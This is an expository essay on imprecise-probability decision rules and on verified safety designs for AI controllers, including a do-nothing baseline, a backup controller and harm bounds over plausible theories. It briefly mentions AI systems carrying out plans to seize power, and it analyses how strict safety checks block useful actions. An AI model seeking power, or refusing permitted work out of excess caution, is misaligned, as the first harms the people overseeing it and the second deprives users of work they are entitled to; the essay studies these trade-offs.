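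If the AI controller is itself DoNothing, the two runs are identical for every $\omega$, and nobody can be both harmed and unharmed in the same run. The event is therefore impossible, so its probability is 0 under every distribution in any credal set, even the vacuous one. The idle controller also passes under any definition of "Harmed" that is the same for both runs.

Whether engineers can certify a controller that does something depends on the credal set. With a contamination set, they can certify a controller that could conceivably harm someone only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 10,000, which means putting more than 99.99% of the weight on their best guess.

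The proof for the idle controller requires the unknowns to have the same outcomes in both runs. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of a fall that has nothing to do with the AI system. If each run draws its own random events, the probability that this person falls in the first run and not in the second is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99%. That is 99 times the limit, although the system did nothing. Under Knightian uncertainty, a verifier that looks for the worst combination and may choose separately for each run can pick a fall in the first and no fall in the second, so the idle controller fails with probability 1.

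Causal models avoid this by keeping background causes fixed while one changes an action and traces its effects. Dalrymple and colleagues use such models to define harm. But their general definition of a world model requires only that it return a set of distributions for each state and action. It doesn't specify how the unknowns in a run where the AI acts relate to those in a run where it does nothing. Engineers who want to compare the two runs have to add that information.

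The specification doesn't count harms that the system fails to prevent, so a medical robot that stands still while a patient chokes satisfies it. It also gives no credit for the people the system saves. Suppose a city's existing traffic signals lead to 1,000 injuries a year, and an AI controller would cut this to 500. Changing the signals also changes who arrives at each junction and when, so some of the 500 would almost certainly have been unhurt under the old timings. One such person is enough for the event to occur. The controller would therefore far exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the event's probability despite halving injuries, while leaving the signals alone would meet the limit.

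A specification could instead limit the expected increase in the number of injuries. The traffic controller would then pass, but so would a controller that deliberately injured one person to save two. The person-by-person comparison forbids this, which is a serious advantage for a machine that acts without anyone's consent. But the comparison seems a poor fit for systems meant to reduce an existing risk.

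Without a comparison to DoNothing, a specification that limited the total probability that anyone is harmed would reject every controller in a busy hospital, because patients come to harm there every day. The comparison excludes this background risk and guarantees that at least one controller always passes.

Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a definition of harm under which inaction can be harmful. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the engineer chooses a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below the default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a patient's outcome is worth 0.9 with treatment and 0.3 without it. If the default is 0.6, withholding treatment is harmful. If the default is 0.3, the utility when the system stays idle, withholding treatment is harmless. The choice of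 default therefore determines whether the machine has a duty to help. Even with this definition of harm, an idle controller would still satisfy the DoNothing specification, because the specification's comparison cancels any harm that occurs in both runs. For inaction to fail, the specification must drop that comparison or also require task success.

### The backup controller

Doing nothing can be more immediately dangerous once a system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a self-driving car on the road would be unsafe, so they want a separate backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

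Dalrymple's thesis describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. Before the main controller takes an action, a verifier checks whether the backup controller would very probably still be able to reach a safe state afterwards. If the check succeeds, the action goes ahead. If it fails, or if the verifier runs out of time, the backup takes over at once. This is safe because the check at the previous step established that the backup could recover from the present state. The proof is by induction, so the system must also start in a state from which the backup can recover. The backup's only goal is safety, which makes it easier to verify.

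Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 50 metres away. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The main controller proposes keeping the same speed for half a second, which would use up 10 metres. The car could still just stop afterwards, so the verifier allows it. Another half-second at that speed would leave only 30 metres, too little to stop in, so the backup controller brakes.

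If the road may be icy, the worst case might be that the car slows by only 2 metres per second each second, and the stopping distance grows to 100 metres. The car must then brake much earlier or drive more slowly. With 50 metres of clear road, its highest safe speed falls from about 22 metres per second to about 14. More uncertainty about grip slows the car gradually, and it comes close to a standstill only if the credal set allows almost no grip.

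In this design, the verifier has to finish its calculation in real time, and the backup takes over if the calculation is too slow, just as it does if the calculation fails. Some inaction therefore results from limited computing speed rather than danger, and a faster computer can make the same system more useful without any new evidence about the world.

The design does not work well for tasks that can't be safely abandoned halfway. Many surgical operations include moments when stopping is as dangerous as continuing. A verifier that required a safe retreat after every action would block such an operation from starting, unless the backup could itself finish it. The backup for the self-driving car is easier to build because a stopped car is usually safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give that backup fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions about the road, and they allow for several levels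 of backup.

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

The verifier also needs a way to decide which possibilities remain plausible after the system makes observations. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a check that runs before each action. A learning system keeps a list of theories about its environment and updates their probabilities as data arrive. One of the theories is true, but the system doesn't know which, and averaging their predictions can hide a danger that only one of them predicts.

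The cautious alternative uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible. Bayesian updating gives a way to define "plausible". If the true theory is on the list, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its weight never falls below $\delta$ times its starting weight. With a starting weight of 10% and $\delta = 5\%$, the system can ignore any theory whose weight has fallen below 0.5%.

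Suppose three theories remain. The first has a weight of 95.4% and predicts no harm, the second has 4.5% and predicts a 30% chance of harm, and the third has 0.1% and predicts certain harm. The average probability of harm is 1.45%, which would pass a limit of 5%. The cautious check drops the third theory as implausible but keeps the second, whose 30% exceeds the limit, so it rejects the action. If later data push the second theory's weight below 0.5%, the check will drop that theory too and allow the action.

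The paper tested such checks on a toy bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. An unusually high payoff counted as an explosion, so the options that looked most rewarding were often the dangerous ones, and a check strict enough to prevent explosions also reduced the agent's reward. Some of this lost reward is unavoidable even with perfect knowledge. The rest is lost to caution, because a bound that covers every plausible theory will usually overstate the danger and exclude some safe options.

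This early result assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the designer has a lower bound on its starting weight. Both assumptions are harder to meet outside a toy problem. If that weight might be as small as one in a billion, the cut-off in the example falls to 5 in 100 billion, and the system has to consider a great many theories that the data have almost ruled out.

Dalrymple's later edition allowed methods of this general kind. The programme's original goal was strict upper bounds on the probability of harm. He broadened it to include estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only with unlimited computation, provided that developers also search adversarially for failures.

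### Replies to the charge that no world model is good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model adequately, so that the guarantees would be worthless or impossible to obtain.

They say that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, and that the verifier should account for it. For instance, a small probability of error at each step lowers the guaranteed probability of safety over a whole plan. This reply addresses false confidence, because a poor model yields only a weak guarantee. It does little to address the worry that the system will be useless, because the more of their uncertainty engineers include, the fewer actions will pass verification.

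Their boldest reply is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that predicts the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. But such a system might make its predictions in a neural network that nobody can inspect, and they themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and open to inspection. Verification also needs more accuracy than an attack does. A system is extremely dangerous even if its plans to seize power succeed only 30% of the time, but a model that is right 30% of the time can't support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

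They add that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety, since every approach relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a convincing defence of explicit assumptions. Testers also make a substantial assumption, that a system will face conditions similar to those in the test. But testers can report what they found without promising a numerical limit on harm, so an inadequate world model undermines a guarantee more than it undermines a test report.

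The replies are most persuasive for narrow tasks. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and Dalrymple and colleagues think that in other domains a model of the environment may also be easier to understand than the policy that acts in it. Physics has precise laws, although they concede that even with perfect physics, we couldn't tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. They also propose monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if the world model appears to be wrong. This protects people from some errors in the model, but it means using the backup more often.

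### ARIA's programme since November 2025

ARIA has since changed how it pursues these ideas. It had planned to fund a specialised team that would train AI systems to build world models and find safety proofs, but it cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the needed skills would soon arrive without a dedicated team. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody.

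Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's programme page, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In version 2.0 of the thesis, dated May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million intended for training AI systems has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Another reason she gives for the change is that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

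Ammann's new thesis keeps the parts most relevant to inaction, including the comparison with doing nothing and the aim of building models that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. For automated control, she describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, which engineers would certify together against performance, safety and robustness requirements. A system that always ran on its backup would therefore pass only if the backup also met the performance requirements. She lists the move from ordinary probabilistic models to imprecise ones among the advances the programme still hopes to make, so the programme can't yet show how often a wide credal set would block a useful controller.

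Software is an easier place to start. When an AI system translates a program from one language to another, engineers can require the new program to behave like the old one, so a program that does nothing fails. The worst case ranges over permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities, which people can often define precisely. But doing nothing can still satisfy the requirements if they cover only security. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet as his leading candidate for a demonstration. A firewall that blocks all traffic would let no attack through, so the specification also has to require that legitimate messages arrive.

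## Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance

Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance eliminate actions that compare badly with the alternatives and permit all the rest, whereas Gamma-maximin usually selects a single action. The three rules therefore often permit an agent to act even though it could lose on average. They rarely require inaction, but they differ in when they forbid it.

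### What each rule eliminates

Interval dominance is the most lenient of the three. It eliminates an action $a$ only if some other action $b$ has a lower expectation above $a$'s upper expectation:

$$\overline{E}(a) < \underline{E}(b).$$

Maximality eliminates $a$ if some single $b$ has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set $C$:

$$E_p[u_b] > E_p[u_a] \quad \text{for every } p \in C.$$

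E-admissibility permits $a$ only if at least one distribution in the set makes it as good as every alternative:

$$\text{for some } p \in C, \quad E_p[u_a] \ge E_p[u_b] \ \text{ for every } b \in A.$$

Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility in 1974. The "E" stands for "expectation". The forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively credits maximality to 1970 work by the economist Amartya Sen. The statistician Peter Walley became maximality's main advocate in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. For interval dominance, Troffaes cites a study that used credal sets to diagnose dementia from incomplete test results.

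Maximality is easy to confuse with E-admissibility. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) sometimes describes a credal set as a committee of experts, each with a different distribution. Under maximality, an action is permissible if, for each rival, at least one expert thinks the action is no worse, and this can be a different expert for each rival. Under E-admissibility, a single expert has to rank the action first or equal first. If there are only two options, each has only one rival, so the two rules agree.

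The three rules give different answers in Troffaes's coin problem, where the chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Another, which pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, has a higher expected payoff whenever the chance of heads is below 0.75, so maximality eliminates the first bet. Interval dominance keeps it, because its upper expectation of 2.78 is above 2.35, the highest lower expectation of any option. The option that pays 2.35 for certain survives maximality, since no single bet beats it throughout the range. But E-admissibility eliminates it, because for each possible chance of heads at least one of the bets has an expected payoff of 2.4 or more.

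Interval dominance can be too lenient, because it compares one action's best case with another's worst case even when the two cases arise under different distributions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler gives an example in which one act yields 2 in one state and 4 in another, while a second act yields 1 and 3 in those states. The second act is worse in both states, but if the agent knows nothing about which state will occur, its upper expectation is 3 and the first act's lower expectation is only 2, so interval dominance rules out neither. Troffaes avoids this by removing options that are worse in every state before he applies any rule.

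Interval dominance is attractive because it is fast. To compare $n$ actions, an agent has to calculate only $2n$ lower and upper expectations, whereas maximality requires $n^2 - n$ calculations. For a thousand actions, that is 2,000 compared with 999,000. Interval dominance never eliminates an action that maximality or E-admissibility would keep, so an agent can use it as a quick first filter. It is less helpful for long plans because, as Troffaes notes, it doesn't work with dynamic programming. That method solves a plan backwards from its last step and is exponentially faster than checking every plan.

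### Proofs that the rules are nested

Every E-admissible action is maximal. If $a$ is best under some distribution $p$, no rival has a higher expected utility under $p$, so no rival can have a higher one under every distribution.

Every maximal action also survives interval dominance. Suppose interval dominance eliminates $a$ because of some rival $b$. Then for every $p$ in the set,

$$E_p[u_a] \le \overline{E}(a) < \underline{E}(b) \le E_p[u_b],$$

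so $b$ is better than $a$ under every distribution, and $a$ isn't maximal.

An action that Gamma-maximin selects is always maximal too. Suppose $b$ were better than $a$ under every distribution, and let $p^*$ be the distribution under which $b$ does worst. Then

$$\underline{E}(a) \le E_{p^*}[u_a] < E_{p^*}[u_b] = \underline{E}(b),$$

so Gamma-maximin would not have selected $a$.

This last proof needs a closed credal set, because otherwise there may be no distribution under which $b$ does worst. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare an option that pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second with an option that pays 0.4 for certain. Suppose the credal set contains every distribution that gives the first state a probability above 0.4 and at most 0.75. The uncertain option then has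 the higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. But that payoff can be arbitrarily close to 0.4, so a rule that compares the lower limits of the two options' expected payoffs treats them as tied.

Although it is always maximal, a Gamma-maximin action may not be E-admissible. The null action can be in exactly this position.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls objects out of a bag. The first three are a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It's hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and Elga considers the view that your probability should cover a range, such as 10% to 80%.

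Let $H$ be a proposition whose probability $p$ lies in that range. Elga describes two bets on $H$ and assumes that the agent values every dollar equally. Bet A loses 10 dollars if $H$ is true and wins 15 otherwise, so its expected value is $15 - 25p$. Bet B wins 15 dollars if $H$ is true and loses 10 otherwise, so its expected value is $25p - 10$. Elga offers the bets one after the other, but suppose for now that the agent may take A, take B or do nothing.

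| Option | If $H$ | If not $H$ | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin requires doing nothing, because each bet has a negative lower expectation. Maximality permits all three options. Bet A is better than doing nothing only if $p$ is below 0.6, and bet B only if $p$ is above 0.4, so neither is better throughout the range. Interval dominance permits all three as well.

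E-admissibility rules out doing nothing. The expected values of the two bets always add up to 5, so at any probability at least one of them is worth 2.5 or more, and an agent who settled on any probability would take a bet. The argument for maximality, which permits doing nothing, is that the agent hasn't settled on one. If it takes bet A and the right probability is 0.8, it has taken a bet that loses 5 on average, and its evidence doesn't exclude that probability.

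Doing nothing is maximal only because maximality allows a different distribution for each comparison. It is at least as good as A when $p$ is 0.6 or more, and at least as good as B when $p$ is 0.4 or less. Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that limits how far apart these distributions may be. If we measure the distance by the difference in the probability of $H$, the rule rules out doing nothing whenever the limit is below 0.2. With a limit of zero it becomes E-admissibility, and with a large enough limit it becomes maximality.

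E-admissibility can also rule out a safe gain. In another example from Schervish and colleagues, the probability of the first of two states lies between 0.25 and 0.75. One bet pays 1 in the first state, another pays 1 in the second, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. Whatever the probability, one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so E-admissibility eliminates the certain 0.4. Gamma-maximin selects the 0.4 because each bet's expected value could be as low as 0.25. A cautious agent could reasonably prefer the 0.4, since it doesn't know which bet has the higher expected value.

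### A coin toss between the bets

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and takes bet A on heads and bet B on tails. Whether or not $H$ is true, it loses 10 or wins 15 with equal probability, so its expected gain is 2.5 whatever the probability of $H$.

| Rule | Permitted among A, B and doing nothing | Permitted once the coin toss is available |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Do nothing | Coin toss |
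| Interval dominance | A, B, do nothing | A, B, coin toss |
| Maximality | A, B, do nothing | A, B, coin toss |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B, coin toss |

All four rules now forbid doing nothing. The coin gives the agent no information about $H$, but it adds an option that is better than doing nothing under every distribution, which neither bet is on its own. As in Soares's tennis match, the agent has to commit before the toss, because even an agent that follows maximality may back out afterwards.

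The coin toss is E-admissible only because it ties with both bets when $p$ is exactly 0.5. At every other probability, one of the bets is better. Jansen and colleagues suggest measuring how firmly an action is E-admissible by the size of the set of distributions under which it is best. Bet A is best for $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5, bet B for $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8, and the coin toss only at $p = 0.5$.

Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always agree if the credal set is closed and convex and the set of options is convex, meaning that the agent may randomise between any of them. For a finite list of basic actions, this follows from the minimax theorem that also governs a randomising Gamma-maximin agent. Suppose $a$ isn't E-admissible, so that under every distribution some action is better than $a$. Then

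$$\min_{p \in C}\ \max_{b \in A}\ E_p[u_b - u_a] > 0.$$

By the theorem, this number is also the highest lower expectation of $u_b - u_a$ that the agent can achieve by randomizing over $b$. So a single mixture of actions is better than $a$ under every distribution, and maximality also eliminates $a$.

If $a$ is the null action, the inequality means that under every distribution, some action has positive expected utility. E-admissibility without randomization therefore forbids doing nothing in exactly the same cases as Gamma-maximin with randomization.

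Walley's result can fail if the credal set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues construct an example with three states and three acts:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $0.2$ |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $p_1$ |
| $g$ | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | $0.2 - 2p_1 + p_2$ |

The probability $p_1$ is at most one third. If it is above 0.2, $p_2$ can be at most $2p_1$, and if it is 0.2 or less, $p_2$ must be strictly below $2p_1$. The act $g$ is never best, because it is worse than the certain 0.2 when $p_1$ is 0.2 or less and worse than $f_2$ when $p_1$ is higher. But no mixture of the other two acts is better than $g$ under every distribution. Any mixture that includes $f_2$ does worse than $g$ when $p_1$ and $p_2$ are close enough to zero, and $f_1$ alone ties with $g$ when $p_1$ is above 0.2 and $p_2$ equals $2p_1$. So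 $g$ is maximal even when randomisation is allowed, but it is not E-admissible.

Adding the missing boundary removes the disagreement. The boundary includes the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three acts are worth 0.2, so $g$ becomes E-admissible too. The exception therefore can't arise for a credal set as usually defined, which includes its boundary. It could matter to someone who makes strict judgements, such as "the first state is more than half as likely as the second", because these exclude boundary points.

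### Elga's sequential version

In Elga's own argument, the agent knows in advance that it will be offered bet A and then immediately bet B, and its opinion about $H$ doesn't change in between. If it accepts both, it wins 15 on one and loses 10 on the other, so it is certain to gain 5. If it refuses both, it gets nothing.

Elga claims that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets. An agent with an exact probability always does, because it accepts A if $p$ is below 0.6 and B if $p$ is above 0.4. Under a permissive rule such as maximality or E-admissibility, each bet on its own is optional, so the agent may refuse both and miss a guaranteed gain of 5. Schervish and colleagues proved that under the rules they study (Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility), no finite set of bets can produce a sure loss if the agent must prefer each one to not betting. That result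 doesn't address Elga's complaint, which is that an agent can turn down a sure gain.

He considers several ways to repair the permissive rules and rejects them all. In one, the agent bets as though its probability were the midpoint of its range, 45%. But then it has to value a ticket that pays $100 if $H$ is true at exactly $45, and someone who objects to exact probabilities should object to exact valuations too. In another, refusing A narrows the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, so that it then accepts B. By the same reasoning, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident that it will rain, though putting on a poncho is no evidence about the weather.

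A more plausible repair is to require the agent to plan ahead, or to judge whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. These proposals forbid Sally to refuse B if she has already refused A, but allow it if she was never offered A. Her beliefs and her possible winnings from B are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that her obligations can't differ. He also concludes that, since no rule works, perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

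Elga gives no further argument for his main premise, that refusing both bets is irrational. He asks readers to imagine such an agent and agree that it has made a mistake. Levi did not agree, and in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) he allows the distribution that justifies a choice to vary. In earlier work that Elga quotes, Levi denied that an agent must use the same distribution for two decisions. This position is harder to defend when the agent knows about both bets from the start and could have had 5 for certain.

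### Replies to Elga

The most successful reply defends Gamma-maximin. At first sight this rule does as badly as the others, since it rejects each bet when offered alone. But Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, point out that the agent can foresee how it will respond to the second offer. The lower expectations of its final winnings are as follows:

| | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | 5 | −5 |
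| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

If the agent has accepted A, it will accept B, and if it has refused A, it will refuse B. The first decision is therefore between a certain 5 and a certain 0, so the agent accepts both bets. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes his criticism, but adds that it can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

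The permissive rules let an agent refuse both bets even if it knows in advance that B will be offered. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) explains that these rules allow either response to B whatever the agent did about A, so the agent can't work out what it will do. Suppose it expects to decide about B by tossing a coin, whether or not it accepts A. Accepting A then adds $15 - 25p$ to its expected winnings, which is negative if $p$ is above 0.6, so E-admissibility permits it to refuse A. It may then refuse B as well. Chandler proved that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all permit refusing both bets even if the agent is certain that it will choose rationally later and remember what it did.

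Mahtani argues that the defence of Gamma-maximin fails too, because people with imprecise probabilities don't bet consistently. Someone asked to pay 45 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it rains at midday next New Year's Day might accept on a whim, and refuse the same bet five minutes later. Such a person can't predict their later choices well enough to reason backwards from them. This is a serious objection if the rule is supposed to describe people. But a program that always calculates lower expectations from a stored credal set can predict its own response to bet B, so the defence works better for machines.

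Several philosophers have instead designed new rules that forbid refusing both bets. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, describes three of them:

- Sarah Moss has the agent act on one distribution from its set and switch to another only rarely.
- Rohan Sud has it avoid any first step that belongs to a sequence no distribution in the set recommends.
- Susanna Rinard holds that it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse either bet alone, but that it definitely may not refuse both.

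Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, similarly answers Elga by treating imprecise probabilities as a form of vagueness.

Bradley considers an agent who faces the two choices about Ellsberg's three-colour urn one after the other, on separate draws. He shows that none of the three rules can justify the usual pattern, because no single distribution supports a strict preference for both red and "not red". Gamma-maximin, by contrast, requires that pattern. An agent that must always act as though it had one distribution can't be averse to unknown odds, and allowing for that aversion was a main reason for using credal sets.

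Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions about sequences are too strong. People still use his conclusion to dismiss worries about paralysis. A recent forum post, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, agrees with Elga and so sets aside an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. The two bets are only weak support for setting it aside, since an agent with a credal set can collect the 5 by following Gamma-maximin and thinking one step ahead.

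### Bewley's inertia

When a permissive rule allows several actions, the agent still has to choose one, and the rule gives no basis for choosing. If its designers make doing nothing the default, the agent can end up as idle as a Gamma-maximin agent.

Truman Bewley built such a default into his theory of agents that can't compare every pair of options. His 1986 paper, *Knightian Decision Theory*, adds an "inertia assumption", under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. It prefers an option only if that option is better under every distribution in its set. In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley tries to make inertia precise and defend it as rational.

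If the status quo is the null action, an alternative is better under every distribution exactly when its lower expectation is positive, which is also the condition under which Gamma-maximin acts. A Bewley agent whose status quo is doing nothing therefore declines both of Elga's bets in the three-way choice and accepts the coin toss. The thresholds for contamination sets also apply to this agent.

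The two rules give different results when the value of doing nothing varies. If the doctor's best guess is a 3% chance of a serious infection and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the chance of infection lies between 2.7% and 12.7%, and treatment is somewhere between 2.4 worse and 7.1 better than waiting. Gamma-maximin requires treatment. Under inertia, given the same patient and evidence, a doctor who has been waiting goes on waiting, and a doctor who has already started treatment continues it.

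Inertia also makes Elga's sequence harder to handle. Suppose the agent's status quo is whatever bets it already holds, and it can't commit to a plan. If it accepts A, adding B would change its expected winnings by $25p - 10$, which might be a loss of 7.5, so it will keep A alone. It foresees this, and because A alone isn't better than nothing under every distribution, it refuses A and then B. Inertia therefore requires the agent to forgo the certain 5, whereas maximality only permits it to. If the agent could commit to accepting both bets, it would, because 5 is better than 0 under every distribution.

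### Levi's tie-break

Levi's agent first eliminates every option that isn't E-admissible, then compares the remaining options by what he calls security, meaning how well they do in the worst case. In the three-way choice, the first step removes doing nothing. If security means lower expectation, the agent then takes bet A, whose lower expectation is −5, over bet B, whose lower expectation is −7.5. Gamma-maximin selects doing nothing because it compares all three options by lower expectation.

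The result depends on how the agent measures security. If the agent compares the two bets by their worst outcomes, the bets tie at −10 and the agent again has no guidance. Elga notes that Levi leaves such matters to the agent's values, and that some values Levi allows would add no second test, so an agent with those values could still refuse both bets in the sequence.

Levi's order also recovers Ellsberg's choices, because bets on red and on blue are both E-admissible and red has the higher lower expectation. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, a 2007 article on Ellsberg's problem, argues that a set of probabilities can make these choices permissible but can't by itself explain why someone would definitely prefer them. It finds a secondary rule of this kind very plausible.

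The tie-break does less to prevent inaction than Elga's bets suggest. When the agent can choose only between one venture and the null action, the Gamma-maximin choice is maximal and therefore E-admissible, since maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are two options. The tie-break then selects it. Walley's result has the same consequence if the agent can randomise freely over a finite list of actions. So with a closed credal set and lower expectation as the measure of security, Levi's agent can differ from a Gamma-maximin agent only when it has at least three options and can't randomise freely over them.

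In those cases the order can produce abrupt changes. Suppose the only coin available costs 0.1 to toss. The toss is now worth a certain 2.4, and it is no longer E-admissible because one of the bets is always worth at least 2.5. Levi's agent, which would take the certain 2.5 if the coin were free, now takes bet A, which might lose 5 on average. A Gamma-maximin agent pays the fee and keeps the 2.4.

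## How often each rule permits a useful action

Gamma-maximin can rule out useful actions, while the permissive rules can allow harmful ones. Like Gamma-maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule usually select a single action, but they also take into account what the agent might gain.

### Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule

An action's regret is the most that an agent could lose on average by choosing it over some alternative. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, measure it over a credal set by looking for the alternative $b$ and the distribution $p$ that make switching from $a$ to $b$ most profitable:

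$$R(a) = \max_{b \in A}\ \max_{p \in C}\ E_p[u_b - u_a].$$

Minimax regret chooses the action with the smallest $R(a)$. The Hurwicz rule, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, chooses the action with the highest weighted average of lower and upper expectation:

$$H_\alpha(a) = \alpha\,\underline{E}(a) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{E}(a).$$

With a weight $\alpha$ of 1 it is the same as Gamma-maximin, and with a weight of 0 it considers only the best case.

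At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, launching the wine has an expected utility between −0.5 and 5.5, so Gamma-maximin forbids it. Launching has a maximum regret of 0.5 and doing nothing has a maximum regret of 5.5, so minimax regret requires the launch. The Hurwicz rule at one half also requires it, because the average of −0.5 and 5.5 is 2.5. When the only alternative is a null action worth 0 in every state, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule at one half always agree, since both act exactly when the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

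Minimax regret also avoids a problem Gamma-maximin had with the doctor's patient, where subtracting the payoff of waiting from every payoff reversed the choice. Regret depends only on payoff differences between actions, which the subtraction doesn't change. Under complete ignorance about the infection, waiting has a regret of 90 and treatment has a regret of 5, so the doctor treats. But if the drug could, in some rare case, kill a patient who has no infection, the regret of treatment rises to 100 and the doctor waits.

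### A count of blocked and permitted actions

The following model is invented only to compare the rules on one scale. An agent receives many proposals, one at a time, and can accept each one or do nothing. A proposal's expected utility lies between $m - w$ and $m + w$, and doing nothing is worth 0. The midpoint $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and $w$, which is at most 1, measures the agent's uncertainty.

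Gamma-maximin accepts a proposal if $m$ is above $w$, which happens in a share $(1-w)/2$ of cases. Maximality and E-admissibility permit it if $m$ is at least $-w$, which happens in a share $(1+w)/2$ of cases. Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule at one half accept it if $m$ is positive, which happens in half of cases.

| $w$ | Gamma-maximin acts | Minimax regret and Hurwicz at one half act | Maximality and E-admissibility permit acting | Permitted although the midpoint is negative |
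|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 50% | 95% | 45% |

The permissive rules in this table often permit a useful action, but in most of those cases they also permit doing nothing. At $w = 0.9$ they require the agent to act in 5% of cases, require it to do nothing in another 5%, and permit either in the remaining 90%. If the designers make doing nothing the default, as in Bewley's theory, the agent acts exactly as often as under Gamma-maximin.

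The share of proposals with a negative midpoint that the permissive rules allow, $w/2$, equals the share with a positive midpoint that Gamma-maximin blocks. Judged by midpoints alone, minimax regret makes no mistakes at all. That is too flattering, because the true expected utility may be anywhere in the range. Suppose an outside observer, who can check the truth, finds that it is equally likely to be at any point between $m - w$ and $m + w$. The Hurwicz rule then blocks a useful proposal in a share $w\alpha^2/2$ of cases and accepts a harmful one in a share $w(1-\alpha)^2/2$. For $w = 0.5$ the results are as follows, as shares of all proposals:

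| Weight on the lower expectation | Accepted | Useful but blocked | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gamma-maximin) | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 14.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 (also minimax regret) | 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 0 (also the permissive rules, if the agent acts whenever it may) | 75% | 0% | 25% |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 permits additional useful actions equal to about 11% of all proposals, and additional harmful actions equal to 1.6%. If a designer thinks one harmful action is as bad as $c$ blocked useful ones, the best weight in this model is $c/(c+1)$, which is 0.75 for $c = 3$ and 0.99 for $c = 99$. Gamma-maximin is best only if the designer thinks no number of blocked useful actions could be as bad as one harmful action.

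This argument for relaxing the worst case depends on the observer's finding, which an agent with Knightian uncertainty can't assume in advance. If the truth always lay at the bottom of the range, half of the proposals that minimax regret accepts at $w = 0.5$ would be harmful, and Gamma-maximin would make no mistakes. Something like this could happen if people submit proposals because uncertain estimates make them look good, since the most attractive estimates are often too high.

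The model also assumes that gains and losses are equally uncertain. With a contamination set, a single disaster can pull the whole range downwards. Let $m$ now be the expected utility under the best guess, $L$ the worst loss and $G$ the best possible gain. Gamma-maximin acts if $\varepsilon$ is below $m/(m+L)$. If $L$ is larger than $G$, minimax regret acts if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{2m}{2m + L - G}.$$

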